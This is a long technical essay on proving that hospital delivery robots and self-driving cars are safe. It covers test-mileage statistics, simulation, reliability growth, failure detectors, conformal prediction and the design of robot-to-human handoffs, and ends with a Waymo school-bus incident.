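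In Kalra and Paddock's example, a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance if nobody died. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. The calculation treats every mile as equivalent, so it assumes that neither the software nor the difficulty of the roads changes during the test.

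Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take much longer. With k deaths, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.96/√k of the rate, so a 20 per cent margin requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, as GlobalSpec also reports. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

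The 100-car assumption is out of date. At the same speed and hours, a fleet the size of Waymo's, with 4,488 cars, would cover 275 million miles in about 15 weeks. Covering 8.8 billion miles would still take about nine years, and the software would change many times in that period. A large company may now find it harder to collect miles that are comparable with one another than to collect enough miles.

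Another option is to count something more common than deaths, such as crashes. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND work, and read a requirement of about 1 million miles off RAND's graph. A hundred cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argues that seat belts and air bags will still stop many crashes from killing people. That is reasonable, but the crash rate is a good guide to the death rate only if driverless cars have roughly the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers.

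Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, is more optimistic and says that validating safety against a fatal-crash criterion typically takes only millions of miles. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because 275 million miles is also in the millions. Young's figure for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles because its roads have so few fatal crashes.

To show that a delivery robot injures someone on fewer than one trip in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 trips without an injury. One robot working at the Deaconess pace would take more than three and a half years to make that many. The hospital could get an answer sooner by counting emergency stops and near misses, as long as it checks that these events predict injuries.

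### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight and concentrate them where the robot starts to fail. Kim's ROBOGATE does this for robot arms that pick up objects. In the main experiment, it first spreads 10,000 trials across eight conditions, including an object's mass, size and friction. It then finds the ranges where the arm succeeds between 30 and 70 per cent of the time and runs another 10,000 trials there. The whole campaign, including 10,000 trials on a second arm, took under 14 hours on one workstation.

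The result is an equation for the boundary where the arm succeeds half the time. For an object of mass m kilograms, the friction coefficient has to be at least (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m). A 100-gram object needs about 0.43. Kim gives 0.62 for a one-kilogram object, but the equation gives 0.82, so the published examples are worth recalculating before use.

The 50 per cent threshold is a more serious problem. Kim recommends using the arm only when friction exceeds 0.49, the point at which it succeeds about half the time. By the same equation, 99 per cent success with a 100-gram object would require friction of about 1.7, well above the highest value tested, 1.2. A hospital would need to know the boundary for 99 per cent success or better, and finding it takes more trials because failures are rare at that level.

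The evidence that the second stage helps is also weak. Kim measures how often the model ranks a failed trial as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Adding the second stage raises the score from 0.754 to 0.780. But Kim reports the same 0.754 for both 10,000 and 20,000 evenly spread trials, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from choosing the trials well rather than running twice as many.

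ROBOGATE has no real-robot evidence yet. Kim plans 500 trials on a real arm, drawn from both the safe and the dangerous regions. If 250 came from the safe region and all succeeded, they would support a failure rate of at most 1.2 per cent there. Until then, the boundary is a good guide to what engineers should test first. Ten thousand simulated trials without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.03 per cent in the simulator, but would not bound the rate in a hospital.

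### Learning from real use

Staged deployment collects evidence while limiting the harm from failures. A hospital might send someone with the robot for its first 300 deliveries, then let it work alone on one floor, and allow it to use the lifts only after another clean run there. In 2016, IEEE Spectrum reported that Google was planning to roll out its cars incrementally, with some intended for sunny places. Each stage can support a claim about the conditions the robot has already met, but it can't show that the next stage will be safe, because the next stage usually adds harder conditions.

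The argument for starting before the evidence is complete is that waiting can also do harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which cars go on sale when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, improve to about 90 per cent safer within 15 years, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives over five decades. But the scenario assumes that somebody knows at the start that the cars are 10 per cent safer. By the earlier formula, estimating the human death rate to within 10 per cent takes about 35 billion miles. The decision is easier for a robot that fetches supplies, because most failures delay someone by only a few minutes.

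Pooling data from several hospitals provides more trips to analyse, and a statistical model can use data from the other sites to refine each site's estimate, to a degree that depends on how similar the sites appear. This works well for estimating average performance across those sites, but a hospital considering its first robot needs to know whether its own building will be difficult. If ten hospitals chosen at random have all had good results, up to 26 per cent of similar hospitals could still have bad ones, no matter how many deliveries were made at those ten.

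### Reliability growth

Reliability-growth models are for systems that engineers keep improving. One widely used version grew out of 1960s work by James Duane, an engineer at General Electric. It assumes that the total number of failures after t hours of testing is N(t) = λtᵝ, where λ sets the scale. If β is below 1, failures are becoming less frequent. The current failure rate is the slope of this curve, βN(t)/t.

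Suppose a delivery robot has had 30 interventions in 300 hours and the fitted β is 0.6. Its average MTBI over the whole test is 10 hours. Its current intervention rate is 0.6 × 30/300, or 0.06 an hour, so its current MTBI is about 17 hours. The average understates the robot's current reliability because it includes early problems that engineers have since fixed.

The model can also be used to estimate how much more testing and fixing the robot needs. If the robot kept improving at the same pace, it would reach an MTBI of 100 hours after about 26,000 hours in total. That is more than five years for one robot at 14 hours a day, or about four and a half months for a fleet of 14. If rare causes make up a growing share of the failures, improvement may slow, which would raise the total.

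These projections assume a smooth curve, but software updates can cause sudden jumps. An update that fixes several problems may introduce a new one, which data from earlier versions can't reveal. The curve is useful for deciding whether further development is worth paying for, but before relying on an MTBI of 100 hours, a hospital should still ask for about 300 hours without an intervention on the version it will use, in its own corridors and lifts.

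## How can a robot tell that it needs help?

Testing can show how often a robot fails, but on each trip the robot also has to work out whether this is one of the failures. If it never asks for help, a wrong turn can lead to a lost sample. If it asks whenever something looks odd, it saves the nurses little work. The robot needs a rule that weighs the disruption of asking against the harm of failing, and an estimate of how likely it is to fail. The rule is fairly simple, but the estimate is much harder to get right, especially in unfamiliar situations.

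### When is a request worth the cost?

Suppose that answering a request takes 2 minutes of a nurse's time and that a failed delivery loses 40, including the time to draw new blood. If help always works, asking takes 2 minutes and carrying on loses an average of 40p minutes, where p is the probability of failure. The robot should therefore ask when p is above 2/40, or 5 per cent. In general, the threshold is the time needed to answer a request divided by the time lost to a failure. If the robot is carrying candy and a failure loses only 4 minutes, the threshold is 50 per cent.

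Help doesn't always work, and it can also do harm. Let h be the probability that help prevents a failure, and w the probability that it ruins a delivery that would have succeeded. If asking costs c and failing costs F, the robot should ask when

p > (c/F + w)/(h + w).

If help prevents 80 per cent of failures and never does harm, the threshold for the blood sample rises only slightly, to 6.25 per cent. If help also ruins 5 per cent of good deliveries, the threshold rises to nearly 12 per cent. Even rare bad advice matters, because most deliveries would have succeeded without help.

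*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a robot that has already failed and must choose a repair. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, the wrong one 11 (including the second attempt), and a question 3. A simulated person gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, a useless one 15 per cent and a wrong one 5 per cent. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis is right less than about 59 per cent of the time. If the penalty for a question is 1 unit, that threshold rises to 82 per cent, and if it is 10, asking is never worthwhile.

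Pathak and Krishna also tested six small, open vision-language models, which interpret images and text, and found that they did not follow this rule. The models asked about equally often when the penalty for asking was four times as high, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Moving the answer "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list cut its use from at least 78 per cent to at most 6 per cent in three of the six cases tested. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on a model's measured accuracy. Larger models may estimate their own accuracy better, but a hospital should check this before relying on a robot's stated confidence.

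Sometimes the robot can consult another sensor before it asks a person for help. When a simulated gripper dropped an object, a classifier identified the cause 99 per cent of the time from force readings but at most 55 per cent from images. Once given the force readings as text, four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause.

A robot with a low chance of success should ask for help only if help would raise that chance. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a study of robots that practise tasks with few human resets, checks a rule of this kind against logged attempts. It estimates how much a reset would raise the robot's chance of success, and values each success at 50 seconds of robot time. A reset takes a person 8.8 seconds, so if human and robot time count equally, the robot should ask only when a reset would raise its chance by more than 17.6 percentage points. If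 a person's time counts three times as much, the gain has to be more than about 53 points.

### Why most alarms are false

A failure detector is a program that monitors a robot and raises an alarm when a run looks likely to fail. Suppose that 2 per cent of tasks fail, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of good runs. In 1,000 tasks, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
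|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Would succeed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 27 per cent of the alarms correspond to actual failures, because there are 49 good runs for every failure. The two failures that raise no alarm are silent failures.

The detector is still worth having. If help always works, the 67 alarms take 134 nurse-minutes and the two missed failures take 80, for a total of 214. Without a detector, the 20 failures would take 800. When the alarm sounds, the chance of failure is 27 per cent, well above the 5 per cent threshold for asking for help.

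If engineers reduce the failure rate to 0.2 per cent and keep the same detector, only about 3.5 per cent of alarms are real, which is below the threshold. The alarms and the remaining silent failures then take up about 111 minutes per 1,000 tasks, compared with 80 minutes without the detector. As a robot becomes more reliable, its detector has to raise fewer false alarms to remain worthwhile.

These figures also hold only if nurses answer the sixtieth alarm as readily as the first. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, warn that too many requests can frustrate operators and lead to alert fatigue. If nurses ignore a third of all alarms, a detector that catches 90 per cent of failures prevents at most 60 per cent of them.

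A seller's false-alarm rate may also be per check rather than per trip. If a detector checks each of the 20 delivery steps and has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each good step, 64 per cent of good trips will have at least one false alarm. A hospital should therefore ask for the rate per trip.

### Timeouts and unfamiliar scenes

Many robots use a fixed rule to decide when to ask for help. The rule that Jiang and colleagues tested on an exploring robot sends an alert if the robot moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explores no new ground for 10 seconds. Such a rule is easy for staff to understand and for engineers to check. But a delivery robot may have to stand still for two minutes waiting for a lift, so it needs a different limit there. A timeout also won't catch a robot that drives to the wrong counter at normal speed.

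Another approach is to detect inputs that differ from the training data. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do this with the numbers in the last layer of the policy's neural network, known as features. Their detector measures how far the current features x are from those in the training data, using a version of the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)).

Here μ is the average of the features in training, and Σ describes how much they vary, individually and together. A given change counts for more in a feature that was nearly constant in training than in one that varied widely. The method doesn't require recorded failures, which makes it attractive for a new robot. Seligmann and colleagues combine it with a second detector because the two catch different failures.

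This approach can raise false alarms because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. Agia tested several detectors on a pair of simulated robots that had to close a box. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the robots still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. Three detectors that compared the scene with earlier successful runs caught every failure, but they also raised an alarm in every successful run. In a hospital, new flooring could cause false alarms in every corridor until someone updated the detector.

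### Plans that contradict each other

Agia's own detector looks for signs that the policy keeps changing its plan. Many learned policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan moves the arm left around an obstacle and the next moves it right, the arm may hit the obstacle.

Agia samples many plans each time and measures how much the whole distribution has changed. Comparing single plans would raise too many alarms, because the policy may pick at random between two good routes. The detector adds up the changes over the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold, which is set so that about 95 per cent of known good runs stay below it. In the box task, one version caught 99 per cent of failures and flagged 6 per cent of successful runs.

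The first detector can't reliably detect a policy that sticks to a bad plan. In tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted off course, it caught only 44 per cent of failures. Agia therefore added a vision-language model that is given the task, the time limit and a video of the run, and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two detectors caught 93 per cent of these failures. The model needs the video, because with only a single image of the box task it flagged every successful run. One of the models, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is acceptable for a robot stopped at the wrong counter but too slow for one about to hit a patient. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be faster and more accurate.

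On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination detected all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successful runs. These are good results, but with so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 69 per cent and the false-alarm rate as high as 45 per cent.

### Learning what failure looks like

A detector can learn from a robot's past failures if there are enough of them. Foresight, a failure predictor by Zhang and colleagues, starts with a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next. The world model takes recent camera images and the robot's planned actions and produces an internal description of the expected result. A second network reads the sequence of these descriptions and gives the run a failure score between 0 and 1. It learns only from whether each past run succeeded, so nobody has to mark when something went wrong.

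The same scene can indicate success or failure, depending on what happened before it. An object should be on the table before the robot tries to pick it up, but if it is still there afterwards, the robot has failed. On real robots, a version of Foresight that judged each moment separately did little better than guessing.

Foresight's balanced accuracy was 94 per cent on the shortest simulated tasks and 78 per cent on the longest, where the best alternative achieved 64 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a method catches and the share of good runs it leaves alone. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose the alarm setting that gave each method its best result. If 2 per cent of tasks failed, and Foresight caught 78 per cent of failures and left 78 per cent of good runs alone, fewer than 7 per cent of its alarms would be real, which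 is barely above the threshold for asking a nurse.

A detector trained on one policy may also fail with another. When Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on π0.5's runs and tested it on ACT's, it ranked failed runs above successful ones 94 per cent of the time. When they trained it on ACT's runs and tested it on π0.5's, it did so 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object and comes back for it, which a detector trained on ACT may mistake for failure. A hospital should therefore retest its detector whenever the robot gets a new policy, even if the new policy is better.

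### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction sets a threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

Suppose that a nurse tells the delivery robot to "take this to the lab", and the hospital has a blood laboratory and a pathology laboratory. KnowNo would handle the request in four steps:

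1. A language model proposes several possible actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The system keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold.
4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the nurse to choose.

If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives a confidence of 0.55 to the blood laboratory and 0.35 to pathology, the robot asks for help. If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.05, the robot goes to the blood laboratory.

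The threshold comes from calibration examples in which a person has marked the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. For a target of 85 per cent, the system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, because 341 is 85 per cent of 401, rounded up. If that score is 0.8, the system keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2.

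This works because a new case that comes from the same distribution as the 400 examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. The chance that its score is no higher than the 341st is therefore 341/401, or just over 85 per cent. When that happens, the right option is among those the system keeps. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor model will leave more options in the set, so the robot will ask for help more often. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter threshold to allow for an unlucky choice of examples. In tasks with several steps, it calibrates on the lowest confidence in each sequence, so the target applies to the whole task.

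In a test with a real robot in a kitchen, KnowNo was set to choose the right plan in 85 per cent of trials. It did so in 87 per cent, compared with 62 per cent without help, but it asked for help in 67 per cent. A simpler method with the same success rate asked in 81 per cent. The robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the arm can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly.

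The most important assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration examples. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee held on test images similar to the calibration set but broke when the images or the mix of diagnoses changed. A hospital robot could have the same problem if it switched from mostly carrying supplies to mostly carrying blood, even if each kind of request stayed the same. The remedy is to calibrate again, or to reweight the old examples if the new mix is known.

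A robot can also meet an average guarantee while doing badly on a small group of requests. If 3 per cent of requests are emergencies and the robot chooses correctly in 88 per cent of the others, it meets its 85 per cent target even if it gets every emergency wrong.

Engineers also use conformal prediction to set alarm thresholds for failure detectors. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes the highest smoothed score from each of a set of good runs and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of future good runs will exceed it. The paper warns that the guarantee may not hold as hardware wears, sensors drift or operators change their behaviour. A hospital needs at least 19 good runs from its own building to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent with this method.

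Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms. A program that raised an alarm at random in 5 per cent of runs would also meet a 5 per cent limit, and it would miss 95 per cent of failures. Agia acknowledges that a guarantee about detecting failures would require data from failed runs.

### A request policy learned from past interventions

Jiang and colleagues trained a policy to alert an operator based on both whether the robot is likely to fail and whether a person could prevent the failure. A failure detector predicts only the first. The policy uses data from the last 100 moments of a run, including the robot's speed, the area it has explored, the obstacles nearby and the time since its last alert. The operator can help by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to.

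Jiang and colleagues trained the policy on records of 134 simulated runs, which they extended with simulated interventions based on the behaviour of 27 real users. The policy gained a point whenever the robot explored new ground and lost one when it didn't. It earned more than 6 points for an alert if a person stepped in and the robot then made any progress, but lost a point if nobody stepped in and the robot started making progress on its own. The researchers also trained the policy to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful an intervention would be.

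This scoring can reward a request for help even if the robot would have recovered without it. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, which suggests the interventions were useful on average.

They then tested the policy with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with the fixed timeouts and one with the learned policy. The participants also had to check labels on objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time.

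| | No alerts | Fixed timeouts | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14 per cent more ground and sent 37 per cent fewer alerts than with the timeouts. This is good evidence that timing matters, since people used the same robot in each session and the order of the sessions was random. Recovery after an alert was about three seconds faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People didn't trust the robot more with the learned policy, perhaps because a timeout alert comes when the robot has visibly stopped.

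The main obstacle to using this method in a hospital is the measure of progress. The amount of new ground covered is a reasonable measure for an exploring robot, but a delivery robot heading for the wrong laboratory also covers ground, so training on this measure would not reward it for asking for help. A hospital would have to score the policy on whether the right sample arrived in time, which would require accurate records of past deliveries.

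### When the helper is a larger model

A robot can also get help from another program. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (Sun, Li and Tian, 2026), π0.5 can call GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, during simulated household tasks. Astra is slow and expensive to run, so π0.5 handles most of the work and a small detector triggers the calls.

The detector takes as input π0.5's internal features, its planned actions and the state of the arm. To train it, Sun and colleagues had π0.5 continue several times from each of 5,055 saved situations, some of them from the failure scenes that Liu and colleagues had compiled. If π0.5 succeeded in one of five attempts, the detector learned to give that situation a help score of 0.8. During a task, the robot calls Astra when at least four of the last five scores pass a threshold, so that a single odd score doesn't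 trigger a call, though one score above a higher threshold triggers a call at once. Astra can then correct the arm's movements or hand control straight back.

The robot succeeded in 195 of 200 runs with Astra's help and 191 with π0.5 alone. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 40 per cent of the time, so the test provides little evidence of an improvement. All the gain came from the hardest of the four task sets, where successes rose from 43 to 47 out of 50.

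The robot asked Astra for help in 61 runs, and in 48 of them Astra handed control back without doing anything. When Sun and colleagues let π0.5 continue alone from the points where it had first asked for help, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time, so many requests were unnecessary. But all 139 runs without a request succeeded, so the detector missed no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate in such runs is at most about 2 per cent. All five failed runs were among the 13 in which Astra took control, so the weak point was the help Astra gave.

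Unnecessary calls to a larger model don't interrupt a nurse or cause alarm fatigue, so a robot can ask the model for help at a lower probability of failure than it would need before calling a person. The robot was slower with Astra available, though, averaging 2.6 actions per second over all runs, compared with 8.3 for π0.5 alone. A hospital robot would also depend on a network link if the larger model ran elsewhere.

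A larger model could also screen requests before they reach a person. Suppose the earlier detector sends its 67 alarms to such a model. The model dismisses 40 of the 49 false alarms, fixes 12 of the 18 real problems and wrongly dismisses two others. It passes the remaining 13 alarms to nurses. The nurses get about a fifth as many requests, but the number of silent failures doubles from two to four. Using the figures above, the nurses' total falls only from 214 minutes to 186, ignoring the cost of running the model. Screening is worthwhile only if the model rarely dismisses a real problem.

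That may be hard to achieve, because the model relies on the robot's cameras. If a tube has rolled under the drawer, neither program can see it, but a nurse can look there. The model also can't free a wheel from the gap in front of a lift. A call to another model doesn't count as an intervention, because no human is involved, so a hospital that compares robots by MTBI should also ask how often each one makes such calls and how they turn out.

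### Why the worst cases get the least testing

A failure detector's detection rate is estimated from past failures, and a good robot has few of them. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, a hospital would need about 1,000 deliveries, or six weeks at the Deaconess pace, to record 20 failures. If the detector caught 18 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. The rarest causes of failure would probably not appear among the 20.

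Researchers can collect more examples of failure by causing them deliberately, as Agia did by changing the size of a box. This is efficient, but it only tests a detector on failures that somebody thought of. A detector can also get a high score for the wrong reason. One of Pathak and Krishna's classifiers was 99.8 per cent accurate at identifying why a robot had failed to place an object in a container, but its accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent from new camera angles. One of the causes of failure involved moving the container, and the classifier had simply learned where the container appeared in the picture.

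Another problem is that the log records silent failures as successes. A detector trained on that log would learn, for example, that it is normal for the label reader to miss a second tube. Setting the alarm threshold using runs logged as successes has the same flaw, since some of those runs failed.

The detector may also fail in the same cases as the policy. If the policy's network represents a glass door as open space, a detector that reads the same network may find nothing unusual. Foresight partly avoids this by using a separate world model, but that model still relies on the robot's cameras.

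In their survey, Kim and colleagues list intervention triggered by uncertainty among the immature research areas. They also distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. By that standard, several of these detectors have statistical support for their false-alarm rates, but only empirical support for their ability to catch failures.

Engineers can make the tests harder by leaving a whole group of failures out of the training data. Pathak and Krishna trained their force-based classifier on mild faults and tested it on severe ones, and then did the reverse. Its accuracy was still 95 per cent in the worse of the two tests. A hospital could leave lift failures out of a detector's training data and then test whether it notices them.

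Some failures will be unlike anything in the tests, so the robot also needs checks that don't depend on what the detector has learned. A scale in the drawer could detect a second tube even if every past run with two tubes had been logged as a success.

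## How should control pass from robot to person and back?

A robot that detects a problem must pass it to someone who can solve it, and later take the task back. Either transfer can fail even if the robot asks for help at the right moment. The person may not notice the request, may act before understanding the scene, or may return control to a robot that is about to repeat its mistake. Much of the remedy is to do things in the right order. The robot should stop somewhere safe before asking for help, the helper should look before acting, and nobody should release the robot before checking what it will do next.

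### A handoff at the lift

Suppose the delivery robot reaches the lifts on the third floor with a blood sample in its drawer. The doors open, but the back wall of the lift is a mirror, and the robot's software classifies the reflection as another robot on its way out. The robot waits until the doors close, calls another lift and meets another mirror. After the third attempt, it asks a remote operator to drive it in. The handoff has eight stages:

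| Stage | What can go wrong | Design answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | The robot stops across the sill and holds the doors open | It backs up to the lobby wall before requesting help |
| Request | Wireless coverage is poor and the request never arrives | The robot repeats the request, then sounds a local alert |
| Acceptance | The alert goes to a whole team, and everyone leaves it to someone else | One named person accepts, or the request moves on after a set time |
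| Awareness | The operator acts on the first picture and misses a visitor beside the robot | The controls stay locked until the operator has viewed every side |
| Transfer of authority | The operator and the policy both send commands, or neither does | Only one of them can command the motors, and the robot displays which |
| Action | The video freezes while the robot is moving | The robot drives slowly and stops if fresh commands stop arriving |
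| Check | The robot is in the lift, but the lift is going up | The operator confirms the floor, the load and the next step |
| Return | The policy detects the mirror again and backs out through closing doors | The operator checks the policy's next plan before releasing the robot |

The safe stop comes first because it determines how much time the other stages can take. The operator can take a minute to look around if the robot is parked against the lobby wall, but not if it is halfway into the lift. The operator also has to plan how to return control before moving the robot. In a lift, for example, the metal walls may block the wireless signal when the doors close. If the robot can't ride down and drive out by itself, the operator should phone a porter instead of driving it in. Brettin and colleagues' car at the construction site got into trouble because its operator had started something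 that neither the operator nor the car could finish alone.

The handoff also needs a deadline. If the laboratory needs the sample within 30 minutes and the walk takes 10, the robot can wait at most 20 minutes before asking the ward to send someone for the tube. Otherwise, the sample may spoil while the robot waits safely in an operator's queue.

Even when only one party can command the motors, anyone near the robot needs to be able to stop it at any time.

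### What monitoring does to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers of industrial plants automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones they can't work out how to automate. The operators then get little practice at running the plant by hand, yet have to do so when something unusual happens, which is when the work is hardest. They also have to monitor a system that nearly always works, and people are bad at this.

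Bainbridge's essay was an argument that drew on experiments about attention. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional step that was twice as long. They missed about 15 per cent of these double-length steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

People who only watch a system can also understand less of what they see. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a computer program that helped people make navigation decisions. Some participants made the decisions themselves with the program's advice, while others only monitored it. When the program failed, people who had monitored full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what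 those facts meant.

A company can avoid the monitoring problem by calling people only when a robot needs them, as Waymo does. The operator is then alert but knows nothing about the scene, including what the robot has already tried. A short replay of the last few seconds would help, and the delay does little harm if the robot has already stopped.

Bainbridge's point about practice applies more to some of the people who help robots than to others. A remote operator for a large fleet may handle edge cases all day and get better at them, but a nurse who frees one robot a month has to remember where the brake release is. A label on the robot probably helps that nurse more than a training course she took last year.

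### How long does it take to take over?

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. In these studies, a car drives itself, an alarm sounds, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to resume steering or braking. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues covered 129 studies and found an average of just under 3 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had a phone or tablet in their hands.

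Drivers vary widely in how long they need to take back control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 drivers taking over at 70 mph, without an emergency, needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching and 6.1 when they had been reading. A system that allowed only the median time would have switched off before half of them were ready.

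Drivers may also take back the wheel before they can drive well again. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control.

In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter studied a task closer to the remote operator's. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and estimate their relative speeds. Accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

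The 3-second average carries over poorly to a robot that has made a safe stop, because its operator can take longer than a driver in a moving car, who has to act before a deadline. But remote operators, like drivers, can probably start acting well before they understand the scene. They may need more time than a driver to understand it, because the driver was already in the car, could feel it move and could look over a shoulder. A remote operator has a few camera views and may have been helping a different robot in a different building ten seconds earlier.

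The nurse who walks up to the robot has the opposite problem, because she can see the whole lobby at once but doesn't know what the robot is about to do. None of these driving experiments measured this problem.

Designers could therefore start by allowing a remote operator about 20 seconds to look, then measure how long their own staff need. This figure is a guess based on animated cars, and an operator may need less time for a quiet lift lobby. Driver takeover times are most relevant where the robot can't stop and a person supervises it while it moves, as in some kinds of surgery.

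### Advice and direct control

Waymo's agents give advice that the car may reject, but Tesla's can drive the car. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on answers from seven US companies, Tesla allows its remote staff to take control at speeds of up to 10 mph. Some of the companies also disclosed how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and operator:

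| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

A dash means the Senate report gives no figure. Tesla and Aurora provided neither an average nor a worst case. Waymo describes its figures as medians, so half of its signals take longer.

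The effect of delay on remote driving depends on speed. Before a car starts to brake, it travels

d = v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃),

where v is its speed, t₁ is the time the picture takes to reach the operator, t₂ is the operator's reaction time and t₃ is the time the command takes to return. At 10 mph, with 150 milliseconds each way and a one-second reaction, the car travels 5.8 metres. At 35 mph it travels about 20 metres. A delivery robot moving at one metre per second travels 1.3 metres, which is still enough to hit someone who steps out of a lift.

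Halving the network delay at 10 mph would shorten the 5.8 metres by only about 70 centimetres, because most of the distance comes from the operator's reaction. Tesla's speed limit therefore probably does more to prevent a collision than a faster connection would. Delay can also cause steering errors, which the formula leaves out. An operator who doesn't see the car respond may steer further, then have to correct in the other direction. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous.

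A few hundred milliseconds of delay matter much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice. Using overseas rather than US staff adds about a fifth of a second to each Waymo exchange, while a person may need several seconds to look at the scene and answer. Delay is a stronger objection to remote driving than to remote advice, though Markey's office treats it as a serious risk of using staff abroad. The one company in the office's report that allows remote driving gave no delay figures.

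Advice can still go out of date if someone steps in front of the car while the agent is thinking. The car has to detect the person itself, and its software can discard the agent's answer if the scene has changed since the request. Zoox told Markey's office that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality. Remote driving has less of this protection unless the vehicle keeps its own collision brake active.

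That brake can also defeat the purpose of direct control. In the lift lobby, the software that detects a robot in the mirror would also stop the operator from driving forward. The operator needs a way to override it for that one obstacle, with the robot limited to walking pace and the contact sensors on its bumper still active.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The empty Waymo robotaxi that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 had already stopped when it requested advice. The fullest account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives the US accident investigator's preliminary findings. The car approached the bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 on a clear morning and was the first vehicle to stop. Children were getting on the bus, which had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended.

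Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove on with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

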